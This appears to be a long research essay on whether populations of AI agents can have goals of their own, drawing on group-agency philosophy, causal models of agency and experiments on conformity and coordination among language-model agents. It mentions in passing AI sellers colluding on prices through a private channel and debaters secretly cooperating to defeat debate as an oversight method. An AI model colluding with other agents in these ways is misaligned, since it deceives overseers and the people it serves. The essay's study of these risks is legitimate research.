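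Pettit says that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that it is hard to see how they could undertake this together unless they were already a group agent. A pipeline avoids this problem because an engineer sets up its procedure. Agents that organise themselves might avoid it by adopting a procedure one at a time. For example, one agent could post a rule for settling disagreements, a second could find it useful and follow it, and then others could do the same. No step would require the group to act, and the group would gradually become an agent as the rule came to guide what its members do.

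Lewis-Martin thinks the theory has a gap, because philosophers of group agency rarely explain what makes a group a single thing, separate from its surroundings. For example, they would need to explain why a company's customers aren't part of it, even though it needs them. He proposes that a group agent consists of the processes that produce and sustain it, and that the group would run down if any of them stopped. This is close to the organisational account of function, and it would make the standard much stricter. A group of three AI reviewers that depends on a company to start it every morning would fail, however consistent its decisions were.

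### Why a lake fails and a swarm may pass

A clear lake fails List and Pettit's test because nothing in it represents the state of the water. The water fleas that help keep it clear respond to food, not to any gap between how clear the water is and how clear it should be. It is hard to say what it would mean for a lake to be wrong about its own water in the way the robot can be wrong about where a bottle is.

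A honeybee swarm can make something like a mistake, as one did when it chose a small nest box over the large one. The number of scouts at each box works as a running estimate of how good the box is. This estimate changes when the box changes, and a large enough number of scouts sets off the swarm's flight. The stop signals help keep the swarm consistent by breaking ties between sites. A sceptic could say that the number of scouts causes the flight without representing anything, so the case for counting the swarm as an agent is good but not certain. If the swarm is an agent, a group can meet the basic conditions for agency even though none of its members understands what the group is doing.

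By List and Pettit's standard, a population of AI agents has a goal of its own if its organisation gives it aims and a picture of its surroundings that are not simply those of its members, keeps both consistent as members and circumstances change, and gets the members to act on them.

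## The view that a group has a goal when assuming one predicts what it does

Applying List and Pettit's test takes a good deal of knowledge about a group's organisation, which people watching an unfamiliar population of AI agents often lack. The last of the five views requires only that assuming a goal helps to predict the group's behaviour, including how it responds when someone interferes with it.

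### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed it for individuals. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics, for example to the gears of an alarm clock. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the clock works as its maker intended and predicts that it will ring at the time set on its alarm dial. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. A chess player does this when expecting an opponent to choose one of the few reasonable moves, perhaps half a dozen, among the many legal ones.

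Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. One objection is that the stance seems to work for everything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answers that the assumption adds nothing here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to match. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often gives predictions that nobody could get in practice by any other method.

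Observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but Dennett thinks that the facts about whether it works are "perfectly objective" and so don't depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker, who can order 500 shares of General Motors in countless ways, using different finger movements and different words, with much the same effect on the market. Martians who traced every particle in one phone call would not see what all such calls have in common.

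*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what makes such a pattern real. A grid of 900 dots might show five black bars, with some specks scattered over it at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. An observer can also ignore the specks, which makes the description even shorter but gets some dots wrong. For a population of AI agents, the full list would be the log of every message and action. If "they are trying to keep the price at $10" lets an observer predict most of what matters in the log, the pattern is real by Dennett's standard, even if some details don't fit.

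### Goals at two levels

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the AI model Claude, applies the intentional stance to groups. He focuses on systems with at least two layers, such as a company and its departments, where it is useful to treat both layers as agents. This excludes a crowd in a shopping centre, because thinking about the individual shoppers predicts more than asking what the crowd wants. On Kulveit's approach, a group and its members can both have goals. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game can each want profit while the cartel also has a goal, provided that both assumptions are useful.

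Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems. He wants one that describes groups and members as the same kind of thing, so that agents can be made up of agents that are themselves made up of agents. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not be enough, because a contract is not an agent. He also wants the theory to cover conflicts between the layers, such as when a group becomes more of an agent at its members' expense.

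A reviewer of Kulveit's post sketched a toy model in which a goal can explain each player's choice but not the pair's. Two players each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and both choose to flip. This can make sense for each player, because someone who expects the other to anticipate any definite choice does best by flipping. It makes no sense as a choice by the pair, because two flips make all four results equally likely, and a pair that preferred one result could get it for certain by choosing it outright. If both had chosen heads, a goal could have explained the pair's choice as well.

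### Changing the world and watching the response

An assumption about goals can also predict correctly by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Someone who assumed that the rock wanted to stop the water would predict its behaviour perfectly, but the rock would behave the same way if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

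The main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. If an experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse mostly ends up on the side opposite to where it heads, a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will head left, while a mouse that just likes going right will still head right.

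A causal game is a diagram of a situation like this, with a node for each decision, chance event and payoff, and arrows showing what affects what. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it eats. Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each of these, called a mechanism, which holds the rule behind it: how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be, or how the mouse decides. Unlike a single push to one side, a change to a mechanism lasts over many trials, so the mouse can learn about it and revise its own rule. If permanently moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule, the cheese is one of the reasons for what the mouse does.

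By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to how actions affect the world, but the trained system generally does not once training has stopped.

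### One agent made of several

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond extend this approach to groups. They start with a detailed causal game in which each member is a separate agent, then look for an abstraction, a simpler model that merges or omits some of the detail. The group is a collective agent if a single rational agent can replace it in the simpler model and the model still correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the members or their surroundings. This meets Kulveit's demand that groups and members be the same kind of thing, since both appear as agents in a causal game.

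The framework allows different definitions of "rational". It represents an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. Each definition is a rationality relation, which specifies the decision rules an agent with those preferences might adopt in each situation. The paper mostly uses *best response*, under which an agent adopts whichever rule gives it the highest expected score while everything else, including the other agents' rules, stays the same. Another relation could describe agents that accept a score close to the highest.

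To compare the two models, a researcher needs two translations. One, written τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. The other, written ω, does the same for interventions. If V stands for what happens in the detailed model and V* for what happens in the simple one, the abstraction is valid if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

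On the left, the researcher intervenes on the detailed model and then summarises the result. On the right, she first translates the intervention into the simple model, then works out the result there. Both procedures must give the same probabilities.

Agents that share an aim can't always be modeled as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents that play best responses can get stuck at 0, because if either switched alone, both would lose their point. The single-agent model leaves out this possibility, so the pair is not a collective agent. But if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and a single agent can replace them in the model.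 Whether a shared aim becomes a goal of the whole group can therefore depend on how the members reason about each other.

### An actor and a critic

Many reinforcement learning systems combine a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, with an actor, which chooses actions. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, and the critic's score depends on how accurate its predictions are. Neither part maximises the reward itself, though the system as a whole seems to. This was puzzling because a standard method for inferring incentives from a diagram of a system implies that neither part has any incentive to influence the state of the world that the reward depends on. Kenton and colleagues suggested treating the system as one agent, but did not explain what justified this.

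Suppose such a system picks which of two posts to show people and is rewarded for each click. The mild post makes 20% of readers angry and the provocative one 70%. Calm readers click 30% of the time. The table gives the critic's predictions after it has learned how often angry readers click.

| How often angry readers click | Predicted clicks, mild post | Predicted clicks, provocative post | What the actor shows |
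| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 40% | 65% | Provocative post |
| 10% | 26% | 16% | Mild post |

When angry readers stop clicking, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches posts. A single agent that wanted clicks would show the same post as the pair in each case. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities when the system makes one choice between two actions, so a single agent that maximises the reward is a valid abstraction of the pair. The pair therefore has an incentive to make readers angry whenever anger brings clicks, and someone who examined the actor and the critic separately could miss it.

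The simple model, however, has no critic, so it can't predict what happens when someone interferes with the critic. If an engineer froze the critic's predictions and angry readers then stopped clicking, the actor would keep showing the provocative post. A group is therefore a collective agent only for a certain range of interventions, which whoever builds the model chooses.

### Goals that predict nothing

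The lectern is a problem for this framework too. If a utility function gives every outcome the same score, any behaviour is a best response to it, so everything counts as an agent if we can choose any utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the predictions from such a description are never false but also never informative. They call an agent *non-trivial* only if it responds differently to the same observations under at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. The lectern and the mouse that always goes right both fail this condition.

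The condition is broad enough to include a marble in a bowl, depending on how the marble is modelled. The marble comes to rest somewhere else if someone reshapes the bowl. Suppose a modeller treats the marble's resting place as its decision and the bowl's shape as the mechanism that determines the height of each place. The marble is then a non-trivial agent whose goal is to be as low as possible, at least if every bowl has only one hollow. (With two hollows, it may settle in the shallower one, which a best responder would not do.) If the modeller instead treats the bowl's shape as something the marble observes, the marble is no longer a non-trivial agent, because it always responds to a given shape in the same way.

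*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes something a mechanism, and that in one version of the mouse example their method finds an agent only if the modeller draws the mechanisms separately. The collective version relies on the same distinction, so it has the same problem. Anyone who finds that a population is a non-trivial agent should therefore give a reason for drawing the diagram as they did.

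### Ruling out a collective agent

People who run AI agents may care even more about showing that a group is *not* a collective agent. The paper proves one such result, assuming that the simple model is valid and that every setting of its mechanisms corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model. The group is then at most a trivial agent if no member's rule changes when mechanisms elsewhere change, and if the simple model preserves every distinction the detailed model makes among the things the group responds to.

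Each of the 50 agents in the congested queue resubmits a job after ten seconds, whatever the server's capacity or the other agents' instructions, so the first condition holds. If the simple model also records everything the agents see, no utility function can make the group a non-trivial agent that wants congestion. Members with fixed rules respond to the same observations in the same way after any intervention elsewhere, so an accurate summary of their behaviour can't show a changed response either.

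The second condition matters because a crude summary can make fixed rules look flexible. Suppose agents send one extra request when the server is a little slow and five when it is very slow, but the simple model has a single category, "busy", for both situations. If long delays become more common, the group will seem to respond more aggressively to a busy server, though no agent has changed its rule.

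It is hard to say whether language models meet the first condition. Once developers stop training a model, it responds to a given text with the same probabilities every time. Taken literally, this would mean that no group of such models could be a non-trivial agent, even a group that read about a change on its forum and rearranged all its work in response. A modeller can avoid this conclusion by including the training process in her description, as Kenton and colleagues include a thermostat's designers. She could also treat each day's work as a separate trial and check whether lasting changes alter what the agents do on later days. An operator can therefore take reassurance from the theorem only about the group as she has chosen to describe it.

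### Five countries and a thousand voters

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to measure how close a group comes to being a collective agent. It had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's score was aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world's total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point but were harmed by the world's total.

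The researchers reduced *a* by a different amount for each citizen, as a tax on pollution might. They then calculated the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no citizen can do better by acting differently while everyone else acts the same. To see whether each country behaved like one agent, they gave countries a score of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate the 1,000 changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the five countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 other sets. The baseline for comparison always predicted the pollution levels from before any change.

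They tried three voting rules. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism collects citizens' reported preferences, uses payments to make honest reports worthwhile, and chooses the pollution level with the highest total score for the country's citizens. Median voting chooses the middle vote. The third rule picks one citizen at random to decide for the country. The errors below are average absolute errors, added up over the five countries.

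| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result is mainly a check that the method works. Adding up the citizens' scores gives a score of the same form, so the single-agent model was known in advance to fit exactly, and the remaining error comes from estimating it. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its low error is more interesting. The random dictator's result shows that the rule makes countries hard to predict from their citizens' preferences, but not that they act without a goal. Its baseline error is already nearly four times as high as the others', because pollution depends on who happens to be in charge, and a single predicted number can't account for that.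 Once someone is in charge, the country does act on that person's preferences.

A low error is also weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. In the single-agent model, a country's pollution is α/2 − δQ, where α measures how much the country wants to pollute and δ how much it minds the world's total, Q. Suppose δ is 0.1. If the country pollutes 4 units and the world 20, that is the country's best choice when α is 12. If it pollutes 7 and the world 23, that is its best choice when α is 18.6. Some α will fit whatever the country does, and the network can output that value. Even a country that polluted more when its citizens paid higher taxes would fit, as long as the network could learn the relationship, because the network would output a higher α when taxes were higher.

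The researchers did limit the network by assuming that the changes affect only α. Their general definition leaves ω almost unrestricted, because they think any further limits should depend on the context. A stricter test would be to calculate each country's α from its own citizens alone, then change only foreigners' preferences and see whether the country responds as predicted. The researchers used changes like this to estimate δ, but the errors in the table come from changing preferences everywhere. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves countries would pass the stricter test by construction. Median-voting countries would probably do well, since the median voter also minds pollution from abroad.

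The simulation is intended as a proof of concept. Because the countries vote on only one question, it can't show whether their views on several connected questions would be consistent. List and Pettit found that aggregating votes can make a group's views inconsistent in this way.

### Is prediction enough?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A measurement shows only how well some formal model fits a system, and that fit depends on how the researcher defines the goal. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that is searching, so an observer can't tell them apart by their behaviour. If there is cheese, the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can distinguish these goals by offering other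 food, but some more specific goal will always fit the results so far.

Dennett accepts part of this. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who both predict Ella's behaviour well using different accounts of what she believes and wants. They make their mistakes in different places and sometimes disagree about something important. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right, and that the patterns they describe can both be real. The same could happen with a population of AI agents. One observer might say that a group of sellers wants high prices and another that it wants high total profits, and both might predict its behaviour well for months. An operator would need to settle the question only if the two goals called for different precautions.

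*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), a paper on the theory of agency, proposes a test that relies less on prediction. The test checks whether a system's internal workings are consistent with having beliefs and acting on them in the best way to reach a goal. This returns to something like List and Pettit's interest in what goes on inside the group. The test also requires a complete model of how the system works, which nobody has for a group of language models.

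The sceptic from plant ecology has a different complaint, that a by-product can be just as predictable as a goal. Interventions can help tell the two apart. In the pricing game, high prices are predicted both by assuming that each seller wants its own profit and by assuming that the market acts like a single owner of all the shops. If the operator doubled one seller's costs, a single owner would move sales to the cheaper shops and might leave the expensive one idle. A seller that cared only about its own profit would not give up its customers unless the others paid it to. If the seller gave them up without payment, the single-owner model would correctly predict something that the separate-sellers model gets wrong. If no intervention separated the two models, the predictive view would give no reason to say that only one of them is true, and an observer could use the simpler one.

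### What it would take to test language models

No published study appears to have applied the method to language-model agents. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest starting with debate, a proposed safety technique in which two AI agents argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Debate works only if the agents compete, because agents that secretly cooperate may form a collective agent that aims at something other than the truth.

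An experimenter could test this by changing the rewards. Suppose that a win for the first debater earns 10 points and a win for the second earns 1. Rivals should both keep trying to win, but a pair that wanted the highest total would have the second debater argue badly. The agents would need to learn of the change, either by being told or through many debates under the new rewards. The experimenter would also need to fit the single-agent model on some reward changes, test it on others, and compare it with a model of two separate agents and a baseline that predicts no change in behavior.

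This is harder than the voting simulation for several reasons. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions under which behaviour can reveal an agent's goal in principle. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to those environments. The paper considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. Jørgensen and colleagues' models also describe agents whose strategies have settled, so the models don't cover a group that is still learning.

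The calculations also grow quickly. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that even two mice in a maze can be hard to model if each has to reason about what the other will do. If each of the 45 agents that searched for security flaws had only two strategies, there would be about 35 trillion combinations. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the group that produced OpenAI's final proof for the Navier-Stokes problem had around 10,000 agents running at once. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest reducing the work by treating each agent's whole way of behaving as one of a few strategies. Christoph Riedl's measure of group integration is related, but it doesn't identify a group's goal.

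*Avalon-M1* describes a possible starting point for applying this view. It reports that after whole organisations of agents were trained on a single reward for their collective result, the agents formed hierarchies and divided up the work differently for different types of task. An experimenter could change what one of these organisations can achieve, for example by making one kind of work useless, and check whether its members reorganise as a single agent with that reward as its goal would. Even if they did, the organisation's goal might be something that usually accompanies the reward rather than the reward itself. *Avalon-M1* calls learning how such objectives generalise "crucial" for understanding how to align groups of agents.

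On the predictive view, a population of AI agents has a goal of its own if modeling it as one agent with that goal correctly predicts how it will respond to new interventions, and does so more simply or more accurately than modeling it without the goal.

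## Experiments in which interacting language models reach outcomes their members do not prefer

All five views allow a group to have tendencies that its members lack. Since 2024, researchers have looked for such tendencies by letting copies of a language model influence one another's choices, then comparing the group's choices with what a single copy chooses alone. In these studies, an agent "prefers" an option if it picks it more often than the alternative. A population shows a collective bias if it favours an option that its members do not favour on their own.

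### A naming game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had copies of one model play a naming game. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24, and each names a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt contains a record of its last five games, but no mention of a population or of changing partners. With three of the four models, the whole population was using one letter by the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

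The letters are all worth the same, so each should win equally often, but some won much more often. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 tries, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier games picked M 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to 50% to be chance. Populations of the same agents still favoured M.

The bias appears once agents have a history. An agent that says M when its partner says Q, then says Q when its next partner says M, picks M 85% of the time in the following game. An agent that fails first with Q and then with M picks Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, this and similar asymmetries have raised the overall chance of M to 56%. Agents then meet M more often, succeed with it more often and repeat it.

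The members are therefore only partly free of the bias. They show none when tested on their first choice, but a single agent would show it if its prompt contained the right history. The bias is in how the model responds to situations that arise when agents play each other.

Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always said the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started unanimous on Q moved to M without any added agents.

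Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and act out its known ending. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that several models were asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. The critics also thought that agreement was trivial, because agents repeat whatever worked last time. But different pairs succeed with different letters at first, so if agents stuck to their first success, the population would never agree. The reply doesn't rule out every influence of training data, but it suggests that no agent was aiming for agreement across the population, and that if the population had such a goal, its members did not share it.

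### What changes in larger groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran the two-word game in populations ranging from two agents to a million, according to Shamim Quadir, writing for one of the universities involved. Running a model for every move would have been impractical, so the researchers first recorded how likely each model was to say each word for all 1,365 possible memories, then used these records to simulate the populations. They tested four models and 11 pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his".

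Interaction sometimes amplified the agents' initial preferences, so that a slight leaning became a near-certain outcome. It also sometimes produced a preference in agents that had started out neutral, or reversed the preference they started with. For example, Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay", a reversal that a test with five agents would have missed.

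With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the larger the population, the more often it settled on "African":

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A population of 1,000 may reach the same result every time because luck matters less in large groups, though it can look as if the population is pursuing a goal. If a coin lands heads 52% of the time, heads will win only slightly more than half of contests of 11 tosses, but almost every contest of 10,000. Similarly, a few early matches can decide which word wins in a small population, but in a large one these accidents mostly cancel out, and small asymmetries in how agents respond determine the result. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

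Large Llama populations never agreed on either "old" or "young", and the researchers could explain this from the model's recorded responses. They caution that their measure of bias compares a group's choice with its members' initial preferences and does not show whether the choice is good by human standards.

### Agreement without a reward

In the naming game, agents score points for matching a partner. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2026 under a slightly different title) describes an experiment without this incentive. Half the agents start with one meaningless label and half with another, such as "k" and "z". The software picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the labels all the others currently support, and asks which label it wants to support. Agents have no memory, get no reward, and are not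 asked to agree.

The researchers tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Most models could agree only in groups up to a certain size, about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest size tested. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, the researchers split them by label and let each part try again, until the parts were small enough to agree.

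*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, a 2026 reanalysis, offers a simple explanation for these limits. It reports that agents follow a strong majority, such as 75% to 25%, however long the list is, but get worse at following a slight majority as the list grows. A large group that starts evenly split can therefore stay split because its members don't pick up on small leads.

These results don't show that language models have a general drive to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave agents the task of reaching agreement, and they often failed even when nobody was sabotaging them. Larger groups did worse. ScienceAlert notes that the study of up to 1,000 agents did not test whether agents could pursue a common goal, divide up work or resist a mistaken majority.

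### A population locked into the option its members disfavour

Meaningless labels leave nothing for a majority to override. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore used 100 pairs of real opinions, from pizza or pasta to open or closed borders. They tested nine models, mostly in groups of 50, with the same kind of list as before. For almost all models and pairs, one formula fits the chance that an agent picks option A:

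P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, which makes P rise from 0 to 1. β measures how strongly the majority influences an agent, and h measures the agent's built-in bias, positive if it favors A.

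Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet. Each atom acts like a compass needle that can point up or down. The other atoms pull it into line with them, and an outside magnetic field pulls it toward one direction. If the atoms' pull on each other is strong enough, a magnet that points down can stay that way in a weak upward field.

For example, the invented values β = 2 and h = 0.1 give agents a modest preference for A.

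| Share supporting A | Chance that the next agent picks A | What happens to A's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98.7% | 98.7% | Stays about the same |
| 50% | 60% | Rises |
| 40% | 40% | Could go either way |
| 30% | 23% | Falls |
| 10% | 6% | Falls |
| 3.5% | 3.5% | Stays about the same |
| 0% | 2.7% | Rises |

An agent that sees an even split picks A 60% of the time, so a population that starts evenly split ends up almost entirely on A. But if only 30% support A at the start, the majority's influence outweighs the agents' bias toward A, and support falls until only about two agents in 50 still pick it. A run of chance choices could raise support for A above 40%, but in this model that would take tens of thousands of rounds on average, with each agent choosing about once a round.

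Temporary pressure can have lasting effects. Suppose almost all of the 50 agents support A, and someone adds agents that always support B. By the same formula, 15 of these are enough to switch the population to B, and it stays there after they leave. Switching it back would take only six agents that always support A, because the original agents are biased toward A.

When Gemma 3 agents had to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", populations that started out evenly split moved to self-identification. When 90% of the agents started on biological sex classification, nearly all runs ended there. The researchers also added 35 agents that always chose biological sex classification and later removed them, and the population stayed with that option. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma populations moved to renewable energy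 whatever the starting split. From fitted curves, the researchers estimate that populations could get locked into the disfavoured option on more than 60% of the option pairs for Gemma, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini.

De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", a term that sounds more alarming than some of the cases it covers, such as a group that stays with pizza when its members prefer pasta. They also estimate each agent's bias from its answers to prompts that list other agents' opinions, so they don't measure what it would choose without such a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) avoids this by measuring the appeal of each option separately. It has agents from 13 models choose one after another, and repeats the process to test whether early choices redirect later ones.

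It is also debatable whether the agents disfavour the outcome, since an agent that sees 48 others supporting B almost always picks B. The population is stuck because each agent stays with B as long as the others do. All of them would have preferred to settle on the alternative together, but none wants to be the first to switch.

### A test of whether a group is more than its parts

In the experiments so far, agents mostly end up doing the same thing. Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses a task that requires them to do different things. Ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. In Riedl's example, the target is 55. If everyone guesses 5, the total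 is 50, and if everyone guesses 6, it is 60, so agents that all think alike can alternate between these totals forever. They succeed if, for example, half of them guess 5 and half guess 6.

Riedl tests whether such a group is more than its parts by measuring how well an observer can predict what happens next from its members' behaviour. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next total is too high exactly when their guesses match. An observer needs to know both guesses to predict whether the total will be too high, because one guess alone gives no information about it. Information that several agents provide only in combination is called synergy.

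One of his tests compares two predictions of the group's next error, meaning how far its total will be from the target:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

V is the group's error and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses, adjusted for the target. The symbol I stands for mutual information, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the ten guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Agents that duplicate one another lower S, because the sum counts the same information several times. Riedl also shuffled the data to see how high the scores would be if the agents' guesses were not coordinated.

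He ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. Agents in the plain condition got only the rules. In the second, each agent also got a persona with a name, job and personality. In the third, agents got personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

All three conditions showed some synergy when Riedl pooled the groups. But the evidence from individual groups is weak. Only about 3.5% of them passed the test at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

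Asking agents to think about the others had a clearer effect. Riedl measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted almost nothing in the plain and persona conditions, but did significantly better than chance with the added instruction. Agents also settled into more distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others. However, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best two, so the extra coordination seems to come from pairs of agents behaving in line with each other rather than anything more complex.

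The instruction didn't make groups significantly more likely to hit the target. Groups did better when they combined synergy with a lot of overlap between agents, which Riedl interprets as a common direction. However, the evidence that the instruction improved results in this way was borderline. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to coordinate, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about what to guess.

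Even a convincing synergy score would not show that a group has a goal of its own. Riedl points out that synergy also arises in very simple systems, such as some models of contagion. In this task, every agent's instructions include reaching the target, so a group that works toward it may only have an aim that its members share.

### Do these populations have goals?

Several of these populations show persistence. Llama 3.1 agents moved from Q back to M, and a population locked into B returns to B after a small disturbance. In the worked example, if an operator switched eight of the 48 B supporters to A, support for A would rise to 20% and then fall back to 3.5%.

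But after the disturbance, each agent sees more support for A and picks B less often, 88% of the time instead of 96.5%. B still recovers because 88% is more than the 80% of agents who now support it. A thermostat, by contrast, corrects more strongly after a disturbance, turning on the heating when the room gets colder. The locked population is more like the magnet, whose atoms also pull less strongly in one direction once some of them have flipped.

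Plasticity is harder to find. Some populations do reach the same outcome from different starting points, as the Gemma agents did with renewable energy, but that alone doesn't show plasticity, since a marble also settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. Anthropic closed the sellers' private channel in its pricing game to see whether they would find another way to reach the same outcome, but none of these studies ran a similar test. Riedl's groups come closest to showing plasticity, because many combinations of guesses add up to the target and agents took on different roles. He could test this further by fixing one agent's guess at zero halfway through a game. If the others made up the difference and kept their roles, that would be good evidence of plasticity, although each member would still have got the aim from its prompt.

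Groups can also end up with results that nobody wants when members pursue their own interests. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had language models write strategies for games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but everyone loses if nobody cooperates. When agents put their own gain first, newer models tended to produce worse results for the group than older ones, and the members' aims are enough to explain this.

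The magnet formula predicts that 15 agents can tip the population to B, and that the locked population will switch to A once support for A passes 40%. On the predictive view, an observer could say that the locked population wants B, but she could not predict either result from that, so assuming a goal adds nothing to the formula.

A better test would start with a population locked into B, give its members a memory and a message board, and then hide the list of who supports what. If conformity is all that keeps the population on B, and the agents don't use the board, they should drift back toward A. If they instead use the board to find out how many still support B, urge others to return when support falls, and stop once it has recovered, the population would be correcting departures from B in a new way. The experimenter would still need to rule out the possibility that each agent had come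 to prefer B. She could replace the agents one at a time with new copies that lean toward A, and privately ask each newcomer which option it prefers. If the newcomers still preferred A but also acted to keep the population on B, their own preferences would not explain the result.

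## Whether copies of one model are many agents or one

In most of those experiments, every member of a population ran on the same model. Copies of a model share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to a text, so they may do the same thing without coordinating. One could even call them a single agent running in many places rather than a group. In that case, the population's goals would just be the model's goals.

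### Two ways to count a grove

Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks that grew from a single seed and share one root system. A trunk lives about 110 years on average, but the grove is probably at least 12,000 years old, because the roots keep sending up new trunks.

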